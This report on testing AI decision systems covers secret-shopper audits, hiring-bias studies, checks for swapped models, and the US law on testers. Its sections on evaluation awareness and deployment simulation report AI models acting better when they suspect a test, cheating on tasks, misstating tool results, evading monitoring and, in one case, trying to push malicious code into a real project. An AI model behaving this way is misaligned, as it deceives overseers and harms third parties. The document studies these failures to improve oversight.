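### Laboratory, vendor and live tests

In a laboratory test, researchers write their own instructions for a general-purpose model and give it invented files, so the results describe how that model behaves with those instructions. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, used real applications to a Texas school district, but as far as they knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants.

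A test of a vendor's product uses the software that employers or lenders actually buy, including its instructions, filters and cut-offs, but testers usually need the vendor's cooperation. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, explain that most hiring systems are proprietary, and suggest that tests of openly available models could approximate how those systems behave. This is a large assumption, because if a vendor deletes names before its model reads a résumé, a laboratory test with names could find a bias that the product doesn't have.

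In a covert test of a live deployment, the invented applicant goes through the whole process, including identity checks and staff. The result is closest to what real applicants experience, but the testers may not know what caused it. If a lender refuses one, the reason could be the credit model, the fraud filter or a loan officer. Kline and colleagues had the same difficulty, because some of their 108 employers probably used screening software and others didn't.

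A lender that reads about bias in a language model therefore has a good reason to test its own system, but doesn't yet know what it will find.

### Two hiring studies that disagree

Two laboratory studies reached opposite conclusions about race. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, used embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely their numbers match the job description's. Gaebler and colleagues used models that write answers, and made eight versions of each real application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes.

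| | Wilson and Caliskan | Gaebler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three embedding models based on Mistral-7B | Eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral |
| Files | 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations | Résumés and interview transcripts from 801 applicants for teaching jobs |
| Task | Rank the résumés and select the top 10% | Summarise each applicant, then rate them from 1 to 5 |
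| Result for race | White-associated names ahead in 85.1% of tests, Black-associated names in 8.6% | Non-white applicants slightly ahead |
| Result for sex | Men's names ahead in 51.9% of tests, women's in 11.1% | Women slightly ahead |

Gaebler and colleagues found gaps of a few percentage points in hiring rates. The 85.1 per cent reported by Wilson and Caliskan is the share of tests with a statistically significant preference for white-associated names. It does not measure the size of that preference, so it cannot be compared directly with those gaps. Wilson and Caliskan made more than three million comparisons, and with so much data even a small preference can be significant.

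Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the same data in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* to estimate the size of the disparity. For one model, they compared white men with Black men on shortlists of 50 and divided the lower selection rate by the higher, which gave an average ratio of 0.763. Under the four-fifths rule, a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, and 55 per cent of the shortlists fell below it. Only 21 per cent fell below a stricter threshold of 0.666.

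Those figures are less dramatic than they look. If a coin toss assigned each of 50 places to one of two equal groups, the average ratio would be about 0.81, and about 48 per cent of shortlists would fall below 0.8. The comparison is rough, because the pool contained many copies of each résumé under different names, so the places weren't independent. But it shows that a ratio from a short list needs to be compared with what chance would produce. The ratio also doesn't show which group got fewer places on a given shortlist.

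### What could explain the conflict

The choice of names may matter most. In Wilson and Caliskan's main test, the white-associated names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the names of Black men, roughly in line with the sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names with the same models, résumés and jobs, Black-associated names were favoured in 51.9 per cent of tests and white-associated names in 22.2 per cent.

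Which list is better depends on the question. If software favours familiar names, and Black applicants have rarer names on average, they will lose more often even if the software doesn't respond to race itself. The first list captures that harm, while the second comes closer to isolating race. Gaebler and colleagues took their names from North Carolina's voter records, picking those that most strongly signalled a race and sex. Allowing for the effect of particular names hardly changed their results.

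The occupation may matter too. Gaebler and colleagues studied only teaching jobs, and secondary school teaching was one of two occupations in which Wilson and Caliskan found a preference for Black-associated names, though only with one of their three models. The studies therefore disagree less about teaching jobs than their main findings suggest. The Texas district's unusual diversity might have influenced the ratings, but Gaebler and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 when they replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia.

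Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the gaps they found come from post-training, a late stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct biases. The embedding models had instead been trained further to match related texts. This difference in training would fit both results, but neither study tested it. Mistral-7B, the model behind all three embedding models, offers one clue. Gaebler and colleagues tested a version of it trained to follow instructions, which showed smaller racial gaps than most of the other models in their study and didn't reproduce the strong preference for white-associated names that Wilson and Caliskan found.

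The cut-off affects how large a preference looks. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and a model adds a tenth of a standard deviation to everyone in one group. If an employer accepts half of the other group, it accepts 54 per cent of the favoured group, a ratio of 0.93. If it accepts only the top 10 per cent of the other group, it accepts 11.9 per cent of the favoured group, and the ratio falls to 0.84. At the top 1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77. An employer with thousands of applicants, which may accept only a small share of them, could therefore break the four-fifths rule with a model that looks nearly neutral at a smaller employer. But a stricter cut-off can't change which group is favoured.

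The amount of text is a weaker explanation, because GPT-3.5 still favoured women and non-white applicants when Gaebler and colleagues removed the interview transcripts and left only the résumés.

Researchers could settle much of this by running both sets of files through both kinds of model with both lists of names. Testing all eight combinations would be an enormous project with human recruiters but a modest one with software.

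Gao and colleagues propose the model's age as another explanation. GPT-3.5, from May 2023, favoured white-sounding names, while the 13 later models either favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.0 percentage points or showed no clear gap. This is good evidence that results for one model don't carry over to the next. But GPT-3.5 is the only model in the study from 2023, so the supposed change between generations depends largely on it. Gaebler and colleagues also found the opposite result for GPT-3.5, which favoured non-white applicants in their study. They used a version from January 2024, longer files and a five-point scale, while Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word yes or no. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

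### What a name swap can miss

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, an earlier version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other jobs or groups of applicants. They recommend testing a model separately for each use.

They also call the method a conservative measure of unequal impact. Suppose the lender's software deletes every name before it scores a file. A test that swaps names will correctly find no difference, but the software may still give lower scores to a group because of its members' addresses, former jobs or way of writing. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the gaps in selection rates changed little. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex from the remaining text almost as well as before.

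The gaps in real applications may come from differences in the groups' qualifications, which is why Gaebler and colleagues used invented variants. They didn't test whether the models' ratings reflected teaching ability.

Comparing two names can also miss a penalty that affects both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name. One of the models it tested, a version of Google's Gemini, rated an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. Another, a version of Anthropic's Claude, rated a well-qualified résumé higher with a man's or a woman's name than with no name. If the lender penalises everyone whose name it can read, a paired test will show equal treatment even though applicants whose names the scanner misses have an advantage.

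Testers should keep failed responses too. In Gaebler and colleagues' study, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B gave no usable rating in 25.7 per cent of cases, and it failed 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for white ones. Researchers can drop such cases or treat them as missing data, but at the lender a file without a score might sit in a queue for a week.

### What 4 million real applications show

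Bommasani and colleagues used real records instead of invented applicants. Their data covered 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted through pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For each position, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees and used it to decide which applicants to recommend. Applicants without a recommendation were unlikely to get any further.

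Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But a combined ratio can hide failures in individual jobs. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 white and 100 Black applicants. A model recommends 70 white and 40 Black applicants for the first job, a ratio of 0.57, and 50 white and 60 Black applicants for the second. The combined totals are 120 and 100, a ratio of 0.83, which passes even though the first job fails.

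Bommasani and colleagues therefore examined each position separately, leaving out those with too few applicants who had reported their race. They could check 772 positions for Black applicants, and 10.6 per cent of these had a ratio below 0.8 that was statistically significant. That figure is corrected for the apparent failures that occur by chance when checking hundreds of positions. Without the correction, it is 17.6 per cent. The affected positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of the 883 positions checked failed, and these received 14.7 per cent of all applications from Asian applicants.

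If Black and Asian applicants for the failing positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have received a recommendation.

A covert test that swapped names would probably have missed all of this. The models scored how people played the games, so two testers who played identically would have received the same recommendations whatever their names. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had examined seven of its models and found that the company constrained them during training to avoid such gaps. Those seven may have had no such gaps, or later applicants may have differed from the people in the training data. The company had also published pooled results that showed no worrying gap. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, told HR Dive that she had expected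 the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice.

The researchers could also use the records to follow individual applicants across employers. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the overall average rate of 41.8 per cent, about 3 per cent would have received none. A more careful calculation, using each position's own rejection rate, also predicted fewer such people than the researchers found. One cause is that different models evaluated the same stored game results, and 42 models served positions at more than one company.

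Kline and colleagues' experiment showed no such clustering of rejections, but it wasn't designed to follow individuals. Bommasani and colleagues had to decide afterwards which invented résumés counted as the same person. It is also hard to tell which of those employers used software. Invented applicants can show how one employer reacts to a name, but they are a poor way to find people whom a whole industry rejects.

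Another test required access to the company's models, so no outsider could have run it. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants on hundreds of its models, and got usable results for 939 people on 495 models. Even the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job. In a simulation where they applied somewhat more widely than they had in reality, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

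Real records also have gaps. Only 40 per cent of applicants reported their race. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and didn't know whom the employers hired. They could show that fewer Black applicants were recommended for some positions, but not whether a fairer model would have picked equally good employees. Invented applicants are better for finding out whether a particular detail caused a decision, because the tester controls everything else in the file.

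Bana advised employers to let some applicants through the first stage at random and see how they do. The lender could similarly approve a random few of the loans it normally refuses.

### Covert tests of live services

Wilson and Caliskan report that researchers have also used names to study mortgage lending and online ad delivery. These services may show each customer something different, so testers first need to know how much the results vary by chance.

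Suppose the lender advertises personalised interest rates in an app. Testers could open pairs of new accounts that differ only in the customer's sex, then use both accounts in the same way, at the same time and from the same city. They should also open pairs of identical accounts. If the rates differ in 12 per cent of identical pairs and 14 per cent of mixed pairs, most of the differences have causes other than sex. The testers would then check whether the mixed pairs favour men or women more often. But new accounts have little history, so the test would miss any bias that depends on months of browsing or spending.

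Public bodies can run covert tests too, as GAO did when it invented applicants for health insurance. But GAO is an audit office, and it didn't test whether the system treated similar people alike. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, made nearly 300 recommendations after an audit of AI recruitment software. Wilson and Caliskan mention the audit but don't describe it as covert.

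A regulator with legal powers may not need much secrecy to obtain records like those from pymetrics, but covert applications would still help check them. If a vendor's files show that every applicant received a human review within two days, the regulator can test this by submitting applications from 50 invented applicants and waiting for replies.

### Checking which model a service delivers

A lender can also act as the secret shopper when it buys AI services. Suppose it pays a supplier for online access to a particular language model that writes summaries. The supplier could save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model.

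A lender's tests could be invalid if it receives a different model from the one it tested. In Gao and colleagues' study, the smaller of two Meta models favoured Black-sounding names by 3.0 percentage points, while the larger showed a gap of 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Tests of the larger model would therefore not have revealed the smaller model's gap.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared answers from three "shadow APIs" with those from the official services. Shadow APIs are resellers that promise access to models such as GPT-5 to people who face high prices, payment barriers or regional restrictions. The resellers' models often behaved differently from the official ones, and the pattern of answers suggested that some resellers were supplying another model under a false name. Three resellers are too few to show how common this is, and a bank that buys directly from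 the developer faces a different risk.

Partial substitution is harder to catch. If a supplier diverts 5 per cent of requests, there is a 36 per cent chance that 20 test requests will all reach the genuine model. With 100 requests the chance is below 1 per cent, but the buyer still has to recognise the few odd answers. Odd answers may also come from an honest supplier that has changed a setting, such as how random the answers are.

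*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, uses a difference between these two cases. Changing a setting tends to make all the answers somewhat more or less typical of the model, while diverting some requests leaves most answers as they were but introduces a few that the genuine model would have been very unlikely to write. The method therefore looks for individual outliers instead of a shift in the average. In trials on real services and artificial mixtures, it detected low rates of substitution with few requests and kept false alarms under control.

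*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to check which model a supplier is using, including statistical tests on the answers and scores on standard benchmarks. It also discusses secure hardware that could prove which model produced an answer, but suppliers would have to install it. In one evasion the paper considers, the supplier spots benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model. The lender would therefore do better to hide its checks among ordinary loan files.

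## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

A test gives misleading results if test cases get better treatment than real ones. At the lender, the language model that summarises files might recognise a test file, the company that runs the software might identify a tester's applications and handle them specially, or loan officers might guess which applicants are invented and check their applications more carefully.

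Testers usually submit covert cases so that loan officers won't know they are being tested, although in a Danish trial of hospital inspections, keeping the date secret made little measurable difference. The company or the model may still detect a test that a loan officer doesn't notice.

### When the company recognises the test

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds, so the steering wheel hardly moves. According to a September 2015 notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software monitored the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. If these matched a test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software cut them back, and the cars emitted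 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Repeating the official test would not have exposed this, because the cars were clean during it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road instead. They connected portable instruments to the exhausts of three diesel cars and drove them through cities, along motorways and up hills. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so faulty instruments were unlikely to be the cause.

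Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars. California's regulator tested them again and still found high emissions on the road. The regulator then repeated one part of the laboratory schedule over and over, which no official test did, and emissions rose in the laboratory too. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

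An auditor of the lender could make a similar comparison. Suppose testers send in 200 applications with blurred payslips, and staff check 90 per cent of them by hand but only 60 per cent of real applications with blurred payslips. Somebody may be picking out the tests, or the test payslips might be more blurred than the real ones, so the auditor should compare the images before accusing anyone.

### Why a language model can suspect a test

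Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that detected tests. A language model can recognise one without anybody having intended it.

A simple credit-scoring model can't tell that it is being tested. It combines a few numbers, such as income, debts and missed payments, by a fixed formula, so an invented applicant gets the same score as a real one with the same numbers. An invented applicant with unusual values may get an odd score, but so would a real applicant with those values.

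A language model processes whole documents, and its training text includes exams, benchmarks and discussions of AI safety tests, so it can detect when a file resembles a test. Saying that a model "suspects" a test is shorthand; researchers look for signs of this in the reasoning it writes before answering or in its internal activity.

Signs that a model can tell it is being tested have become common. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) put their rate at 1 to 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for later experimental models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its recent tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of them, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*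 (2026).

The rate depends heavily on the test, so the lender can't assume it will be 96 per cent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote that someone was evaluating its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It did so in 44 per cent of runs of a test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, but in none of 300 runs that asked questions about scientific literature. A routine loan file may look more like the second task. A model can also recognise a test without saying so in writing, so a rate of zero doesn't prove that the model missed the test.

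### Suspicion and changed behaviour

A model may consider whether it is being tested and then do what it would have done anyway. Suppose the lender tests the model's summaries. Let q be the share of test files that the model takes for tests, a its error rate on those files, and b its error rate on the others. The test will measure an error rate of qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose the model invents a missed payment in 0.5 per cent of the files it takes for tests (a) and 2 per cent of the files it takes for real (b). If it takes 96 per cent of the test files for tests (q), the measured error rate will be 0.56 per cent. The lender will then expect 56 false summaries in 10,000 real files, but if the model takes all of those files for real, there will be about 200. If a and b are both 2 per cent, the measured rate will correctly be 2 per cent, whatever q is. AISI's figure is a value of q, but the danger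 depends just as much on the difference between a and b.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving the same either way. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow it to notice a test but ask it to behave consistently regardless. Anthropic also reported that in 43 per cent of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The figure for its Opus 5.5 model was 36 per cent. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic's tests make the model look safer than it is.

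Researchers can measure the effect by giving a model the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, applied this method to AI agents that met warnings or restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did make a difference, and correct and wrong descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. All six models studied also did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, so these tests made the models look less safe than they were.

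A small experiment on a newer model seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result very tentative and chose the line from several because it seemed the most revealing. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the two studies may not conflict.

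Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model look better behaved than it is. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they added it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

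Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence about a model, even if the model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway. This seems right because a model that mistakes real people for part of a simulation during a test could make the same mistake in real use.

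Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better in the recreated situation, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers can make test cases realistic by taking them from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation, which gives real customers' messages to a model that the public can't use yet. This reverses the secret-shopper test, in which an invented customer visits a service that is already open.

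Suppose OpenAI wants to know how a new model, X, will behave when it replaces the current one, Y. The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI removes identifying details from recent conversations with Y and picks users' messages at random. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and deletes Y's reply and everything after it.
2. X writes a new reply to the chosen message.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
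4. OpenAI fixes the instructions for a grading model, which checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, c. The share of replies that show it, written r_c(X → Y), is the forecast of r_c(X), the rate when the public uses X.
5. After the release, the same grading model checks a sample of X's real replies, and OpenAI compares the result with the forecast.

The last step is unusual in AI testing because it lets a developer find out how wrong its test was. The lender could do the same by deleting the old summaries from last month's borderline files and having the new model write its own.

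Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about the use of a tool. They registered their forecasts publicly the day before looking at the real rates. They had registered an earlier set before the model's release but then improved the simulation, so the final forecasts did not strictly precede the release. Forecasts for two of the earlier releases were retrospective.

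### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested how well Deployment Simulation predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared its forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three changes of model, there were 13 cases in which both methods could make a forecast and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54 per cent).

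Three of the baseline's six misses were ties because its prompts produced no extremist content from either model. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, and Deployment Simulation got all four right while the baseline got two. Nobody knows before a release which rates will move by that much, so the results for all 27 comparable cases also matter. Deployment Simulation got 20 of those right and the baseline 16, a much smaller advantage.

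The method also forecasts the rates themselves. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
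| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were very good, and the last two got the direction wrong. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Across all the releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

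A developer could instead assume that rates of misbehaviour will not change. Deployment Simulation was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no better on the overall score that the researchers had chosen in advance. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. It is therefore more useful for warning that a rate may change than for refining the estimate of a stable rate.

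To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any large difference in rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the biggest errors came from the simulation, and with a perfect one, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

### Could the model tell?

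Williams and colleagues also checked whether replayed conversations looked like tests. They gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as evaluations. For standard tests of coding, mathematics and alignment, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 per cent. The model seemed to rely mostly on obvious features such as exam-style questions.

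Some of the real conversations that the model mistook for evaluations came from users who were trying it out or asking for help with schoolwork. Real use therefore includes some messages that look like tests, and a realistic set of test cases should include about the same proportion of them.

A model that can spot tests when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for "metagaming", or thinking about how it is being overseen or graded. They found it in 0.12 per cent of real conversations, 0.08 per cent of replayed ones, and between 0.8 and 76 per cent of runs in the standard tests. The results are encouraging, but GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025 and newer models may notice more.

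The lender could run a similar check on its invented applicants by mixing 200 test files with 200 real ones and asking a language model to classify each as real or invented. A model that guessed would get between 45 and 55 per cent right about 95 times in 100. If the model gets 80 per cent right, the test files are not realistic enough. They may all have round-number incomes, for example, or covering letters with no spelling mistakes.

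### What a replay leaves out

Only a developer has a large supply of its users' recent conversations, and even OpenAI's sample was incomplete. It included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. The error rates above may therefore not apply to a lender that sends payslips to a model through its own software.

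Outsiders can use public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million chats from 2023 and 2024, from users who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats to forecast failure rates, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that 95 per cent of such forecasts came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this accurate can separate common failures from rare ones, but they can't certify that a failure rate is below a limit.

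The public data worked much less well for six kinds of misbehaviour involving agents, which use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat's conversations are old and mostly short, with at most two user messages in about two-thirds of those sampled.

Public data lets outsiders compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. They acknowledge that this judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI, so comparing the two would not have revealed a bias they shared.

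Agents are difficult to replay even with private data. An agent that deletes a file or sends a payment during a replay does real harm, so OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using coding agents. They showed a third model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated record only 11.6 per cent of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the share rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

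Researchers can also study real agents after release, which is closer to measuring a car on the road. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions from a public collection and from the research group Transluce's own work. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. This method needs no simulation, but it finds failures only after they have affected somebody.

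A replay is also a poor way to find rare attacks, because random samples tend to miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also can't include attacks that people will invent for the new model. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red teaming, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists both deployment simulation and adversarial auditing among the company's current methods.

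A replay also leaves part of a decision system untested, because it stops at the model's reply. If the lender replays 2,000 files, it will learn how often the new summaries report a missed payment that never happened, but not how often an officer would notice the mistake before refusing the loan. To find out, the lender could mix some of the new summaries into officers' ordinary work and have a second officer check every decision before the applicant hears of it.

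## Who may test an AI system, and who must act on the findings?

OpenAI can replay its customers' conversations because it holds the records. An outsider who wants to test a lender usually has to apply through its website like anyone else, and inventing an applicant will probably break the site's terms of service. In the United States, researchers have long worried that doing so might also be a crime.

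### When a false account is a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, forbids people from obtaining information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access they are allowed. If a website's terms decided who was authorised, anyone who lied on a sign-up form could be committing a crime.

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to find out whether hiring sites such as LinkedIn and Monster rank candidates differently by race or sex. They planned to post fake job seekers and fake jobs, then compare the rankings. Because this would break the sites' terms, they and others sued the government in 2016, arguing that prosecuting them would violate their right to free speech.

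In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that breaking a public website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. Users access a computer without authorisation only if they get past an "authentication gate", such as a password that shows they have a right to the information. The judge reasoned that terms of service give people poor warning of what is criminal because they are long, changeable and seldom read, and that enforcing them through the criminal law would let every website owner write part of that law. Since the planned research was legal, the judge dismissed the case without ruling on free speech.

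The decision leaves several risks for someone testing the lender. A company can still sue a tester who breaks its terms. The court did not decide whether a letter ordering a tester to stop would withdraw permission to use a public site, or whether testers may use false or borrowed business details to reach private parts of a site. The court's example of a typical authentication gate is a request for a Social Security number, so a tester who invents a number to pass the lender's identity check faces more legal risk than one who invents only a name and an email address.

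The law firm ZwillGen's *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020) notes that the decision does not bind courts elsewhere in the country. In 2021 the Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly, in *Van Buren v. United States*. The ACLU, the civil-liberties group behind Wilson and Mislove's case, welcomed that ruling in its *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing*, which concludes that breaking terms of service is not enough on its own to create liability. This goes further than the ruling, because the Court declined in a footnote to decide whether contracts and policies can limit a person's access.

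A tester who knowingly makes a false statement on a loan application to influence a federally insured bank's decision also risks prosecution under Section 1014 of the federal criminal code. The rulings on website terms don't affect that law. A private tester could reduce the risk by asking about interest rates and not applying, but would then learn nothing about how the credit model evaluates applications.

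### Why bias testers have less protection

Section *9-48.000* of the Department of Justice's manual, which dates from May 2022, directs federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. When the department announced the policy, it said it had never given prosecutors this direction before. The policy defines good-faith research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, while taking care to avoid harm and using the findings mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner is not acting in good faith.

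This definition doesn't cover a tester who checks whether the lender's model undervalues contract workers' income, because that tester isn't looking for a security flaw. But under another part of the policy, prosecutors will not treat creating fake accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites as a crime merely because it breaks a contract. Although the policy doesn't mention loan sites, the same reasoning should apply to any website where anyone can register freely.

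The lender can end that second protection by sending the tester a clear written order to stop, after which the department considers the tester unauthorised. A security researcher who received the order could still cite the instruction not to charge good-faith security research, but a bias researcher could not. The lender could therefore stop an unwelcome discrimination test more easily than an unwelcome security test.

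Neither tester can enforce the policy in court, because it only guides prosecutors. The law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* adds that the policy has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA or on state laws against unauthorised access.

The department has recognised the gap. In 2024 a senior official, Nicole Argentieri, said that independent research on AI can also help protect people from discrimination and bias, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. But in May 2026 the manual still had its 2022 wording.

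Copyright law poses a smaller problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. In 2024 AI researchers asked for an exemption, and the Copyright Office recommended against it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* explains that the head of the office thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from Section 1201. Another federal agency that advises on telecommunications had supported an exemption.

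According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the refusal was partly good news for testers because the office took the view that Section 1201 doesn't cover jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, or getting around limits on how fast a person can send requests. Breaking encryption to study bias probably remains illegal, although security researchers have an exemption.

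The U.S. Copyright Office reconsiders exemptions to Section 1201 every three years. On 28 October 2026, it announced that it would recommend renewing all but one of the current exemptions, which should preserve the exemption for security research. It also grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes and invited comments from December (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

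### Asking companies for a promise

Companies can remove much of this uncertainty themselves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI developers promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend those people's accounts for the testing (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 AI researchers publicly called for such protection that year.

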